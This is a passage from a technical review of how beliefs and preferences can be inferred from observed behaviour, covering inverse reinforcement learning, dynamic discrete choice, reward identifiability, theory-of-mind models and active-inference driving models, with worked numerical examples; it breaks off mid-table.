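Realists who accept this need information from something other than ordinary choices. Baccelli (2015) argues that any complete solution has to use preferences that go beyond choices, such as preferences between hypothetical situations. Nau, quoted in Baccelli (2019), writes that true probability makes sense only as a primitive concept, which people reveal through verbal reports. Jacques Drèze held that choices can reveal a person's probabilities only for events that the person can influence. Baccelli (2019)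 disputes Drèze's claim and argues that expected utility is the worst case, because some rival theories of choice allow fewer substitutions, or none, if the value of a prize does not depend on the act that delivers it. Even then, Baccelli warns, the "beliefs" in those theories may partly reflect a dislike of uncertainty.

The remaining option is to keep state-independence as a modeling choice, which is reasonable in many experiments. For example, if the states are the colors of a ball drawn from an urn and the prize is a few dollars, there is little reason to think the color affects what the money is worth. Savage's postulates also offer a partial check, because a participant who violates P3 or P4 cannot have state-independent utility.

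Baccelli replies that arguments from simplicity are most convincing when a theory needs an empirically doubtful assumption. State-independence does not meet these conditions, because economics as a whole can do without it and choices cannot fully test it. Some rival descriptions predict exactly the same choices, so passing the check is no evidence that the assumption holds. The case for it has to come from knowledge of the states and prizes, which differ between experiments. That case is strong for the urn and weak when the states involve illness, mood or the death of a relative.

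Savage replied to Aumann that the example misdescribes the prizes, which should include the result of the operation. Mr. Smith wins either "$50 and the operation has failed" or "$50 and the operation has succeeded", and each of these can have a fixed value. But Savage's method compares acts that give the same prize in every state, so Mr. Smith would have to evaluate an act that gives him "$50 and the operation has succeeded" even if his wife dies. Baccelli objects to such impossible acts and points out that Savage's reply rules out state-dependent utility by definition, even in insurance, where economists find the idea useful.

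Active inference models usually assume that preferences are state-independent. In the formula for expected free energy, the log preference ln C(o) depends on the observation and not on the hidden state, so a reward has the same value in every state. A researcher can relax this assumption as Savage suggested, by treating a reward on a good day and a reward on a bad day as two different observations with separate preferences. But each added preference can also compensate for a false belief, as a liking for the left arm did in the maze.

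## What sequences of actions add, and what they leave open

In most behavior, each action changes the situation in which the person chooses the next. When a driver brakes, for example, the gap to the car ahead is different a second later. An observer who follows such a sequence sees how the person acts in many situations, which ought to reveal more than one-off choices do. But each action also depends on where the person expects it to lead, so the observer has more beliefs to infer.

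Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a branch of machine learning, uses an agent's observed behavior to estimate the reward function the agent is pursuing. Econometricians do the same with the choices of people and firms, and call this dynamic discrete choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both fields and shows that they have arrived at almost the same mathematics.

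### A model of choices over time

Both fields describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, with a set of states S and a set of actions A. Taking action a in state s brings a reward r(s, a) and leads to state s' next with probability p(s' | s, a), which depends only on the present state and action. A reward that arrives one step later counts δ times as much, where the discount factor δ lies between 0 and 1. Unlike the agent in the maze, this agent sees the state directly. In Rust's 1987 study of bus maintenance, for example, the state was a bus's mileage, and the actions were to keep the engine or replace it.

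The agent chooses according to three equations:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + δ Σ_s' p(s' | s, a) V(s')

V(s) = σ ln Σ_a exp(Q(s, a)/σ)

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σ_a' exp(Q(s, a')/σ)

Q is the value of taking an action now and choosing as usual afterwards. V is the value of being in a state, a smoothed version of the highest Q available there. The policy π gives the probability of each action in any state. The scale of choice noise, σ, has the opposite effect to the precision γ, so the agent takes the best action more reliably as σ shrinks.

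Econometricians usually attribute the noise to temporary influences on the reward that the agent notices and the observer does not. Many IRL researchers instead assume that the agent values varied behavior for its own sake. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that both accounts predict the same choice probabilities. Multiplying σ and every reward by the same number also leaves these probabilities unchanged, so van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, follow the usual practice and set σ to 1.

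### Counting the unknowns

Suppose an observer has watched an agent long enough to know its choice probabilities in every state exactly. The probabilities in each state sum to one, so the record contains |S|(|A| − 1) independent numbers. To explain them, the observer can adjust |S||A| rewards, |S||A|(|S| − 1) beliefs about the next state, and one discount factor.

With three states and two actions, that makes 6 + 12 + 1 = 19 unknowns against 3 observed numbers. With ten states it makes 201 against 10. (Rawat and Rust print a formula that gives 22 unknowns in the smaller case. They count three fewer rewards, as if the observer already knew one in each state, and six more beliefs, because they do not use the fact that probabilities sum to one.)

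### When the observer knows the agent's beliefs

Even an observer who knows p and δ still has six rewards to infer from three numbers. Take Dora, who goes to work by train and can leave home early or later. She arrives on time 90% of the time if she leaves early and 40% of the time if she leaves later, and she knows these figures. Arriving on time is worth 4 to her, arriving late is worth 0, and leaving early costs her 0.8. With δ = 0.9 and σ = 1, her log odds of leaving early are

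−0.8 + 0.9 × (0.9 − 0.4) × 4 = 1

so she leaves early 73% of the time. Emil takes the same trains and has the same beliefs. He doesn't care when he arrives, but he likes the quiet of the early train, which gives leaving early a reward of 1. His log odds are also 1.

Following them into the office would not show the observer how much they value having arrived on time. If both have time for a coffee when they are punctual, the observer can learn whether they prefer coffee to starting work, but they would make the same choice if the rewards of both options were 4 lower.

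The general rule uses a function h that assigns any number to each state. Replace the reward with

r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + δ Σ_s' p(s' | s, a) h(s') − h(s)

The value of each state s then falls by h(s). Replacing V with V − h in the equation for Q confirms this, because the two terms that contain h(s') cancel and leave Q(s, a) − h(s). All actions in a state lose the same amount, so the agent chooses among them as before. Emil's rewards are Dora's with h set to 1.44 at home, 4 after a punctual arrival and 0 after a late one. His reward for leaving early is therefore −0.8 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 4 − 1.44 = 1.

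Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described such changes in 1999 and called them potential-based reward shaping. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that no other change of reward leaves the policy unchanged, so the observer is missing exactly one number per state. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions.

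Dora and Emil would behave differently if the train service changed. Suppose they both read a new timetable under which leaving later gives an 80% chance of arriving on time, up from 40%. Dora's log odds fall to −0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 4 = −0.44, so she now leaves early 39% of the time, while Emil still does so 73% of the time. An observer with records only from before the change would have no evidence for one prediction over the other.

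### When the agent's beliefs are unknown too

Now let the agent have a subjective model q, which may differ from the true p in any way. Choose any q, and any function V that assigns a number to each state. Then set the reward to

r(s, a) = σ ln π(a | s) + V(s) − δ Σ_s' q(s' | s, a) V(s')

where π is the policy that the observer has recorded. An agent with this reward and these beliefs behaves exactly as recorded. Two lines are enough to verify it:

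Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + δ Σ_s' q(s' | s, a) V(s') = σ ln π(a | s) + V(s)

σ ln Σ_a exp(Q(s, a)/σ) = V(s) + σ ln Σ_a π(a | s) = V(s)

The second line shows that V is the agent's value function, since the probabilities in each state sum to one. The choice rule then gives exp((Q − V)/σ) = π(a | s). Cao and colleagues state this formula with the true transition probabilities in place of q, but their proof does not require the probabilities to be true.

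If rewards are unrestricted, therefore, behavior in one environment cannot rule out any belief about transitions, however absurd. Fred believes that leaving later gets him to work on time 65% of the time, but it actually does so 40% of the time. He dislikes leaving early as much as Dora does, but his reward for arriving on time is 8. His log odds of leaving early are −0.8 + 0.9 × 0.25 × 8 = 1. Grace believes that leaving later always gets her there on time. She values punctuality as much as Dora does, but the crowds on the later train reduce her reward by 2.16. Her log odds are 1.36 + 0.9 × (0.9 − 1) × 4 = 1, so she too leaves early 73% of the time, although she thinks it makes her less punctual.

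In the case with three states and two actions, the formula leaves the observer free to choose three values of V, twelve beliefs and δ. That makes 16 free numbers, which matches the 19 unknowns minus the 3 observations.

The simplest choice is V = 0 everywhere, which makes the reward σ ln π(a | s). In each state, the actions the agent takes more often then have higher rewards, and the future has no influence. Rawat and Rust point out that this "trivial estimator" fits any record perfectly. The reward is useless as an account of what the agent wants, but the fit alone gives no reason to reject it.

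The construction assumes that q stays fixed. If people learn from each journey, changes in their behavior may reveal something about their beliefs, as in the two-arm example.

### What active inference rules out

Active inference models usually attach preferences to observations and not to actions. This restricts the rewards, so the construction above no longer works for every belief. Suppose a researcher models the commuters with two outcomes, arriving on time and arriving late, and assumes that they have no habits and nothing to learn about the trains. The log odds of leaving early are then γcΔq, where c is the log preference for arriving on time over arriving late, and Δq is the believed gain in punctuality from leaving early. (These models rarely include a discount factor.)

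With γ = 1, log odds of 1 are compatible with Δq = 0.5 and c = 2, or with Δq = 0.25 and c = 4. They are not compatible with the belief that both departures are equally reliable, because someone who believed that would leave early half the time. Grace's belief fits only if c = −10, a strong wish to be late, so a researcher who is confident that commuters like to be punctual can rule out that belief.

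The restriction reduces the number of unknowns, but not enough. If the agent sees the state directly, three states need only two preference parameters, because adding a constant to every log preference has no effect. With the twelve beliefs, there are still 14 unknowns, not counting γ, and only 3 observations.

It is also an assumption about the agent, and it can be wrong. A researcher who fits this model to Emil, using the true reliability of the trains, will conclude that he values punctuality at 2. The model then predicts that he will leave early on 55% of days under the new timetable, but he will do so on 73%. The researcher could explain Emil's behavior by adding a separate preference for a quiet train or a habit of leaving early, but either addition would again make Grace's belief a possible explanation alongside a liking for punctuality.

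IRL researchers often make a similar restriction by assuming that rewards depend on the state and not on the action. Kang gives the condition under which known beliefs then determine the rewards up to a constant. The only functions Φ for which Φ(s) − δE[Φ(s')] is the same for every action must be constant functions. Roughly, this means the available actions must lead to sufficiently different states. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* provides algorithms that test whether the rewards are identifiable in deterministic environments.

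When such a restriction holds, it can help. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment in which researchers disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot after training. Adversarial IRL, which tries to separate the reward from the shaping term, had learned a reward that let the robot develop a new crawling gait. A robot trained by a method without this separation failed completely. However, Kang shows that the separation is guaranteed only if rewards depend on the state alone, transitions are deterministic and connect the states in a suitable way, and training reaches its exact optimum.

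### Accurate beliefs and known rewards as assumptions

Econometricians usually remove the twelve unknown beliefs by assuming rational expectations, meaning that the agent's beliefs match the true probabilities. They can then estimate p from the recorded transitions and treat it as what the agent believes. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption. If the researcher knows how bad leaving early is for Fred, the assumption halves the estimated value of punctuality to him, just as fixing A at the true figures halved the estimated preference in the maze.

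Some IRL methods make the same assumption implicitly. "Model-free" methods never estimate p and instead use the recorded transitions to calculate the agent's values. This saves computing time and avoids errors from a badly chosen model of the environment. But, as Rawat and Rust explain, it still assumes the agent expected what actually followed each action.

The assumption that beliefs are unbiased can fail for experienced decision makers. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) describes work by Victor Aguirregabiria and Arvind Magesan on how McDonald's and Burger King chose how many stores to have in the United Kingdom. They found significant evidence that Burger King's beliefs were biased. Assuming unbiased beliefs made the estimated effect of competition substantially too small.

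Researchers can relax rational expectations if they restrict something else. The same survey reports that Yonghong An, Yingyao Hu and Ruli Xiao identify subjective beliefs in problems with a final period by assuming that rewards and beliefs stay the same over time. In the last period, choices depend only on immediate rewards because there is no future to consider. Earlier choices then show how the person's expectations change the decision. In problems without a final period, they need to assume rational expectations about at least one part of the state. Researchers can also fix the rewards. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis that set the server's reward at 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. With some restrictions on the form of servers' beliefs, the researchers could then estimate what servers believed about their chances.

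Rational expectations and a known δ still leave one free number per state. The usual remedy is an anchor action, an action in each state whose reward the researcher claims to know, typically zero. Kang's proof that this is enough has three steps:

1. Ratios of choice probabilities give the differences between the Q values in each state, since σ ln[π(a | s)/π(a' | s)] = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a').
2. With a reward of zero for the anchor action a₀, its value comes only from the future, so V(s) = δ Σ_s' p(s' | s, a₀) V(s') − σ ln π(a₀ | s). This equation has a single solution for V.
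3. V and the differences together give every Q, and subtracting the discounted future value from each Q gives the reward.

Kang calls the anchor a normalization and not a restriction, whereas Rawat and Rust consider it "far from innocuous". Both are right, because an anchor never prevents a model from fitting the observed policy but can make its predictions wrong when circumstances change. Suppose a researcher correctly sets Dora's reward for leaving later to zero, but also sets the reward to zero in the two arrival states, where she has nothing to decide. The calculation then returns Emil's rewards, and the researcher will wrongly expect the new timetable to have no effect on her. *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality* (2026) documents the same problem in other models of choice.

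Sometimes outside knowledge justifies the anchor. Rawat and Rust give the example of people who read serial fiction online and can stop at any time. A reader who stops gets nothing more from the story, so zero is a reasonable reward for stopping.

### Predictions that survive the ambiguity

A researcher can predict how behavior would respond to a change without knowing the true rewards, provided that every reward function compatible with the data gives the same prediction. *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) gives conditions under which this holds. It holds when the change adds an amount to the rewards that the researcher can specify in advance, such as a fixed subsidy. It also holds when the change removes an action, as long as any states that disappear with the action do so in a suitable way. It generally does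 not hold when the change alters the transition probabilities, raises or lowers some rewards by a percentage, or gives one group of people the rewards of another.

The commuters illustrate the difference. Each percentage is the probability that a commuter leaves early, and all of them currently do so 73% of the time.

| Change | Dora | Emil | Fred |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bonus worth 2 for arriving on time | 87% | 87% | 81% |
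| The reward or cost of leaving early doubles | 55% | 88% | 55% |
| Leaving later gets people to work on time 80% of the time, and they know it | 39% | 73% | 48% |

Dora and Emil respond identically to the bonus because adding the same amount to both reward functions leaves the shaping term between them unchanged. Doubling the reward for leaving early has opposite effects on them because she dislikes leaving early and he enjoys it. Fred responds less to the bonus because he thinks leaving early does less to earn it. Kalouptsidi and colleagues' result about fixed additions therefore depends on knowing the agent's beliefs, which they take from the recorded transitions.

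Their applications show that this matters in practice. To estimate a model of firms that enter and leave a market, a researcher has to fix some payoff, often by setting it to zero. If the researcher wrongly sets firms' fixed costs to zero, staying in business looks more profitable than it is. The model can then match how often firms enter only if its estimates of entry costs and of the money a firm recovers on leaving are too high. It still fits perfectly, but it overstates how much a percentage subsidy for entry would affect turnover in the market. Setting the money recovered on leaving to zero instead can even reverse the direction of the predicted effect.

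They also reexamined a study of American farmland that had set some of the costs of switching between crops and other uses to zero. They rejected the zeros after using land resale prices as separate evidence of how much owners expected to earn in the future. The model predicted the same long-run response of land use to crop returns with or without the zeros. But its predictions for an increase in the cost of replanting, which resembles a tax on fertilizer, were different, and some were in opposite directions.

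A researcher can also answer some questions about well-being. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that ln π can replace the unknown reward when comparing the total rewards of two policies in the observed environment. The shaping terms cancel from one step to the next, leaving only the term for the starting state, which is the same for both policies. For both Dora and Emil, always leaving early is worth ln(0.731/0.269) = 1 more than always leaving later. The same calculation gives 1 for Fred, but this is only the gain he expects, and at the true odds he would gain −0.8 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 8 = 2.8. A false belief can therefore mislead the researcher about how much a change would help someone, even when not knowing the reward doesn't affect the comparison.

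When a prediction depends on unidentified rewards, the researcher can report a range. *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals*, by Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, shows how to calculate the lowest and highest values of an outcome consistent with the data and the researcher's assumptions.

### When the discounting is unknown or inconsistent

Different discount factors, like different beliefs, can be combined with different preferences to produce the same behavior. If Dora had δ = 0.45 and valued punctuality at 8, she would make the same choices as she does now. Van der Laan and colleagues treat δ as known because estimating it requires further assumptions or other data. Cao and colleagues prove that observing behavior driven by the same rewards under two known discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, would determine the rewards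 up to a constant.

These results assume exponential discounting, in which each step of delay reduces a reward by the same factor. People's choices often fit hyperbolic discounting better, where a reward t steps away has a weight of 1/(1 + kt). *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates the difference with a gym membership. Buying it has a reward of −1, exercising −16, and enjoying the benefits afterwards 30. With k = 1, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the outset, so it is better than going home. Once the person has paid, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

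Such a person's behavior depends on how they deal with the conflict. A resolute person buys the membership and exercises as planned, a naïve one buys it but doesn't exercise, and a sophisticated one foresees that they wouldn't exercise and never buys it. An observer who assumed exponential discounting would have to conclude that the naïve person likes buying memberships or made a mistake.

The reward remains ambiguous even when the discount function is known. Skalse and Abate prove that the noisy choices of naïve and sophisticated agents determine the reward only up to a generalized form of shaping. They also show that this ambiguity can change the prediction of what a person would do with consistent, exponential discounting. In nearly every environment that ends after a limited number of steps, any reward has an alternative that produces the same observed behavior but different optimal behavior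 under exponential discounting, unless the person's discounting and exponential discounting reduce a reward one step away by the same factor. An app for helping people follow their long-term interests could not work out those interests from their behavior alone.

Their proofs also assume that the agent's beliefs about transitions are known. Someone who buys a gym membership and then goes home may discount consistently but have learned only after paying that the training was harder than expected.

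## Estimating beliefs and preferences together

Several research groups have estimated an agent's beliefs and preferences together. Many combinations of beliefs and preferences fit the same behavior, so each method needs a further assumption to choose between them.

### How people read one another

People attribute beliefs and desires to one another all the time, usually after seeing very little. *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe) proposed that they do this by running a model of planning in reverse. On this account, observers rely on a principle of rationality, expecting other people to act sensibly given what they want and believe. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) extended the idea to inferring beliefs and desires jointly. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger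 and colleagues, 2017) added what the person can see, and inferred all three from how the person moves around a space.

Suppose Helen leaves her office and sees a noodle stall. She walks past it to look round a corner where a curry stall sometimes stands, finds nothing there, and comes back for noodles. An observer will conclude that she prefers curry and thought the curry stall might be there. If the detour costs her one unit of utility, it is worthwhile when

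(chance that the curry stall is there) × (how much more she likes curry) > 1

Multiplying a 90% chance by an advantage of 2 gives 1.8, and so does multiplying a 20% chance by an advantage of 9. An observer who finds one of these pairs more plausible is relying on a prior.

Helen's return is more informative, provided the observer also assumes that she believes what she sees. The observer then knows that, after looking round the corner, she no longer expects to find curry there, and can conclude that she would rather have noodles than go without. This assumption lets the observer infer what a person believes about anything they can see, but inferences about their beliefs about what is out of sight still depend on the prior.

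To test such models, researchers show people an agent moving through a simple two-dimensional scene, ask them what the agent wants and believes, and compare their answers with the model's. The thesis *Bayesian Theory of Mind* uses this method. In *The Development of Joint Belief-Desire Inferences*, Richardson, Baker and colleagues write that the Bayesian account explains adults' judgments well, and they investigate how the ability to make such judgments develops. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) models how people infer goals, beliefs and plans that fit together, and uses this to explain how people interpret statements about what someone else believes.

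This research is about observers. If their judgments match the model's, they probably resolve the ambiguity with assumptions similar to the model's, but any of those assumptions could be wrong about the person they are watching.

### Donuts, vegetables and a closed noodle shop

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) used a similar approach to learn the preferences of agents that make systematic mistakes. The agents may have false beliefs and discount the future hyperbolically. The setting is a small grid of streets with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two donut stores.

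An agent called Alice follows the shortest route toward the cafe but stops to eat at the second donut store on the way. This is puzzling whether she wanted a donut or the cafe, because the first donut store was slightly closer and she could have kept walking to the cafe. Another agent, Beth, reaches the cafe by a longer route that avoids the second donut store.

Evans and colleagues use temptation to explain both paths. Alice is naïve, like the gym member who pays and then goes home. She sets out for the cafe without foreseeing that a donut will be more attractive once it is close. Beth is sophisticated, so she foresees the temptation and takes a route that avoids it.

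This explanation works only if Alice's preference for the cafe is neither too weak nor too strong. Suppose the second donut store is five steps from the start, the cafe is three steps beyond it, and a reward t steps away has a weight of 1/(1 + t). At the start, Alice heads for the cafe only if its utility divided by 9 exceeds the donut's divided by 6, so she must like the cafe more than 1.5 times as much as the donut. At the door of the donut store, she gives in only if the donut's utility exceeds a quarter of the cafe's, so she must like the cafe less than 4 times as much.

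False beliefs are another possible explanation. Alice may want a donut and not know that the first store is open. If the noodle shop on Beth's route is closed, she may have gone there for noodles, found it shut and settled for the cafe. The inferred preference depends on the assumed belief. Beth's path suggests that she likes noodles a lot if she was confident that the shop was open, but her path is no evidence of whether she likes them if she knew it was closed.

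Evans and colleagues describe each possible agent by its utilities, its beliefs about which places are open, its discount rate, its choice noise, and whether it is consistent, naïve or sophisticated. They then use Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each agent is, given its path. The numerical quantities have independent, uniform priors over limited ranges. Because of these priors, when two explanations fit the path equally well, the one that works for more values gets a higher posterior probability. In the example above, if both utilities can lie anywhere between 0 and 10, about 21% of the possible pairs would make Alice give in to temptation. If the cafe's utility can only go up to 5, the share falls to 10%, even though Alice's behavior is the same.

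The researchers compared their model with human judgments in three experiments. In the first, 120 people knew that the agent had accurate beliefs and had already seen it go to the cafe twice. They rated four explanations of either Alice's or Beth's path. The highest-rated explanation was that Alice gave in to temptation and that Beth avoided it. The other three explanations were that the agent wanted variety, liked long walks or preferred donuts.

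In the second experiment, people saw one path with no history and no assurance that the agent was well informed. In their own words, 31 people explained Alice's path and 40 explained Beth's. The three leading kinds of explanation for each path were the same for people and the model. In both cases, false beliefs and simple preferences ranked above time inconsistency, an explanation that requires a narrow range of utilities. One participant wrote that Alice "did not know there was a closer location".

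In the third experiment, an agent chose a donut store in two episodes and the cafe in one, where it took the same detour as Beth. A model without time inconsistency infers that the agent prefers donuts, because the agent chose them more often, and has to treat the detour as noise. The full model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the cafe, and 54% of 50 people judged that it does. Evans and colleagues report a margin of 7 percentage points on the human figure, so it is compatible with an even split, but it still shows that people do not simply count choices.

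Human judgment is also a weak test of whether the inferred preferences are correct, because nobody knows what Alice "really" wanted. Evans and colleagues list finding an alternative as a priority for further work.

### What drivers expect and what they want

Wei and colleagues use a car-following model to learn the driver's hidden states, beliefs and preferences from recorded traffic. The model has 7,670 parameters, compared with a handful of unknowns in the gridworld models.

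The recordings come from drones above a 175-meter stretch of highway in China. The dataset includes only vehicles following another within 60 meters and excludes lane changes and merges, which leaves 1,254 trajectories averaging 14 seconds. The model receives the distance to the car ahead (the headway), the relative speed, and looming, which is how fast the image of the car ahead is growing relative to its size. The model chooses among 15 levels of acceleration or braking.

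The model groups situations into 20 hidden states. It learns which observations belong to each state (A), how acceleration and braking change the state (B), and how strongly the driver prefers each state. Because these preferences are for states rather than observations, the driver's preferred headway also depends on which headways the model has learned to associate with the preferred states. The model can plan up to three seconds ahead.

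Besides confusing a wish for a short headway with a belief that it will grow, a fit to the accelerations alone can cause a practical problem. Wei and colleagues warn that it may settle on beliefs so far from reality that the simulated driver fails to recognize its situation, and crashes or does nothing. They therefore added a prior that favors beliefs that predict the recorded observations well. At each time step, the fit adds up

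ln P(recorded acceleration | beliefs so far) + λ ln P(next observation | earlier observations and actions)

The first term rewards a model for explaining what drivers did, and the second, weighted by λ, rewards it for predicting what they then saw. A small penalty keeps the model from treating the observations as unreasonably variable. The method chooses between explanations that fit the behavior equally well by assuming that drivers understand traffic well. If the headway did not grow after drivers chose not to brake, this assumption favors explaining their behavior by a preference for short headways.

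The researchers tried weights of 0.2, 1 and 4, and chose 1 as the best compromise between predicting observations and predicting actions, though neither criterion measures whether the preferences are right. In the fitted model, the most preferred situation is a headway of 18 meters with no relative speed and no looming. The researchers point out that this agrees with a theory that drivers seek a manageable risk of a crash, and that drivers in the recordings accelerated little in such situations.

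The researchers fitted one model to all the drivers, so the estimate of 18 meters describes the group, and an individual driver could prefer 12 meters or 25. Some of the model's predictions were split between different accelerations, probably because drivers had reacted differently to similar situations.

The researchers compared the model with a standard rule-based model of car following and with two neural networks that imitate drivers directly. One network used only the latest observation, and the other, a recurrent network, used the whole history. They trained each model 15 times from random starting points and tested it on other vehicles in the same lanes and on vehicles going the opposite way, where traffic was faster and less dense.

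| Test | Same lanes | Opposite lanes |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the driver's next acceleration | Better than all three rivals | Better than the rules, similar to the networks |
| Staying close to the recorded path in simulation | Better than the rules and the recurrent network, worse than the simpler network | Same order |
| Collisions in simulation | More than the rules (which had none) and the simpler network | None for any model |

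In the same lanes, the simulated cars typically stayed within 1.8 to 2.8 meters of the recorded path, less than the length of a car. The collision rate varied widely between training runs of the active inference model and was 1% or less in the best runs.

In one collision that the researchers examined in detail, the simulated driver braked correctly at first. About three seconds before impact, its beliefs stopped responding to the growing image of the car ahead, and its choice of action became uncertain. The recordings contained no crashes, so the model had never had to represent one.

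They then kept the learned preferences and replaced the learned beliefs with simple physics in which the car ahead holds its speed. All the collisions disappeared. This suggests that the preferences were reasonable and the learned beliefs caused the collisions, although the new version also used a different planning method, which may have contributed. The new version strayed far from the recorded path more often, probably because it did not account for the car ahead being unpredictable.

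The collisions also limit what we can learn about people from the fitted beliefs. Human drivers certainly recognize that a car rapidly getting larger in their view is a danger. The accuracy prior rewards correct predictions only for situations in the recordings, so the model's beliefs about other situations may be false and also differ from what the drivers believe.

Wei, Garcia and colleagues (2023) had already encountered this problem in *World Model Learning From Demonstrations With Active Inference*, using a model that also controlled steering. The main version, which had no accuracy prior, predicted the recorded controls well and never hit the car ahead, but some simulated drivers drifted out of their lane and did not steer back. According to the learned beliefs, there was almost no way to return from bad states to good ones. Adding a term for accurate prediction, with a weight of only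 0.01, did not noticeably improve the driving. The drivers stayed in lane better when the researchers gave them more useful signals, including the direction of a point on the lane's center line 30 meters ahead.

### Rewarding accurate beliefs in inverse reinforcement learning

The same prior can be used in IRL. Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, had already proposed estimating the reward function, the agent's beliefs about transitions and the true transitions together. Their method uses no prior and relies instead on the form that the researcher chooses for each part, such as a reward that is a weighted sum of a few known features. An expert's choices can then provide evidence about transitions that never occur in the record. For example, if an expert avoids a shortcut, the shortcut may not lead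 where it seems to.

Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that such estimates are generally ambiguous without a prior. A fit that makes the expert's actions look better than the alternatives can either raise the reward r or make the believed transitions q more optimistic. The researchers also show how one offsets the other. If the assumed beliefs change from q to q', the values and the behavior stay the same when the reward changes by

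Δr(s, a) = −δ Σ_s' [q'(s' | s, a) − q(s' | s, a)] V(s')

This is the any-belief construction of the previous section, written as a change from one explanation to another.

Their prior on beliefs is

P(q) ∝ exp(λ Σ ln q(s' | s, a))

where the sum covers every recorded transition. A larger λ expresses more confidence that the expert understands the environment. The more common approach has two stages, in which the researcher estimates the transitions from the record, fixes them, and then estimates the reward. In the Bayesian method, the expert's choices also affect the estimated transitions.

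The researchers tested the effect of λ on a five-by-five grid in which an expert travels from the lower left corner to the upper right. They gave each method 100 trajectories of 50 steps. Each method had to express the reward as the probability that each square is the target. The correct answer is 1 for the upper right corner and 0 elsewhere.

| Method | Probability of the true target | Target and its two neighbors together |
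|---|---|---|
| Two stages | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| λ = 0.001 | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| λ = 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| λ = 10 | 0.41 | 0.89 |

All four methods gave the true target the highest probability, but a stronger prior placed the remaining probability much closer to it. The grid's rules forbid diagonal moves, yet with λ = 0.001 the estimated beliefs often had the simulated expert expecting to make them, mostly towards the goal, which is the optimism the researchers had predicted. The two-stage method's errors pointed in random directions. Because the expert's actual beliefs matched the grid's true rules, the test could only favor a prior that the expert's beliefs are accurate.

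The researchers' main theoretical result is that a high λ makes the learned behavior robust. When the beliefs predict the recorded transitions well, maximizing the likelihood comes close to maximizing

(the expert's total reward in the real environment) − (the total reward that the learner expects in its own model)

To increase this difference, the fit lowers what the learner expects. The prior keeps the learner's predictions close to the truth in recorded situations, so the learner becomes pessimistic only about situations that the expert never entered. A policy planned with these beliefs avoids unfamiliar situations, where a model learned from limited data is most likely to be wrong.

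This pessimism is useful for a robot but doubtful as a description of the expert's beliefs. An expert who never takes a shortcut may think it is dangerous, or may know it is safe but dislike the scenery.

The researchers also prove an upper limit on how much worse the learner can do than the expert. This limit multiplies errors in predicting the expert's actions by 1/(1 − δ), and errors in the beliefs about transitions by 1/(1 − δ)². At δ = 0.99, which they used for their robot experiments, these factors are 100 and 10,000. They conclude that methods that do not explicitly encourage accurate beliefs, such as that of Herman and colleagues, should not be expected to perform well in general. The theorem supports this only indirectly, because a high upper limit on the loss does not show that the loss will be large.

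The robot experiments used three simulated bodies, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2D, from a standard benchmark. For each body, the algorithms received ten expert trajectories and one of three larger sets of recorded transitions, giving nine settings. Wei and colleagues tested two versions of their method, one that solves the full problem and a simpler one that relies on the robustness result. Their methods beat the earlier algorithms in six settings and came very close to the best in two more. In the ninth, HalfCheetah with the "medium-replay" data, an algorithm with an explicit penalty for uncertainty was clearly better. The full version beat the simpler one in seven settings but was less stable during training.

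These scores measure how well the learned policies control the robots. They support the method as a way to imitate experts, but they do not test whether the estimated rewards and beliefs match the experts' own.

### Separating poor eyesight from a love of light

A belief can also be uncertain because the agent's senses are noisy. Straub, Schultheis and colleagues (2023) estimated both how noisy an agent's perception is and the costs it tries to minimize, in *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty*. Inverse optimal control is closely related to IRL, and a cost is a negative reward.

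They demonstrate the problem with an agent that has to reach a target in a dark part of a room. The agent sees its own position less clearly the farther it is from a light on the far side, and the standard deviation of its error is σ times its horizontal distance from the light. (Here σ measures perceptual noise, not choice noise.) The agent may also like the light for its own sake, which the model represents as a penalty of c times the squared distance from it. An agent that goes to the light before it approaches the target could have poor eyesight, a liking for light, or both.

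In a test on 100 simulated paths of an agent with σ = 0.2 and no preference for light, the method's estimates of both were close to the true values. A comparison method that did not model perception wrongly inferred a preference for the bright part of the room.

The researchers could separate the two because they specified almost everything else. They assumed they knew how the agent's movements change its position, how noise depends on distance, the form of the costs, and how the agent updates its beliefs and plans. Only the strengths and the target were unknown. Perceptual noise also has effects that a liking for light does not, such as more scatter around the target when the agent stays in the dark. To use this information, the method tracks what the agent might believe at each step, given its path so far, and averages over the possibilities. It does not need a record of the agent's beliefs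 or muscle commands.

Straub and colleagues tested the method on four other tasks. For each task, they drew 100 sets of parameters, simulated 50 trajectories from each set, and estimated the costs of effort and final speed and the noise in movement and in perception.

| Simulated task | Median error of their method | Median error of the comparison method |
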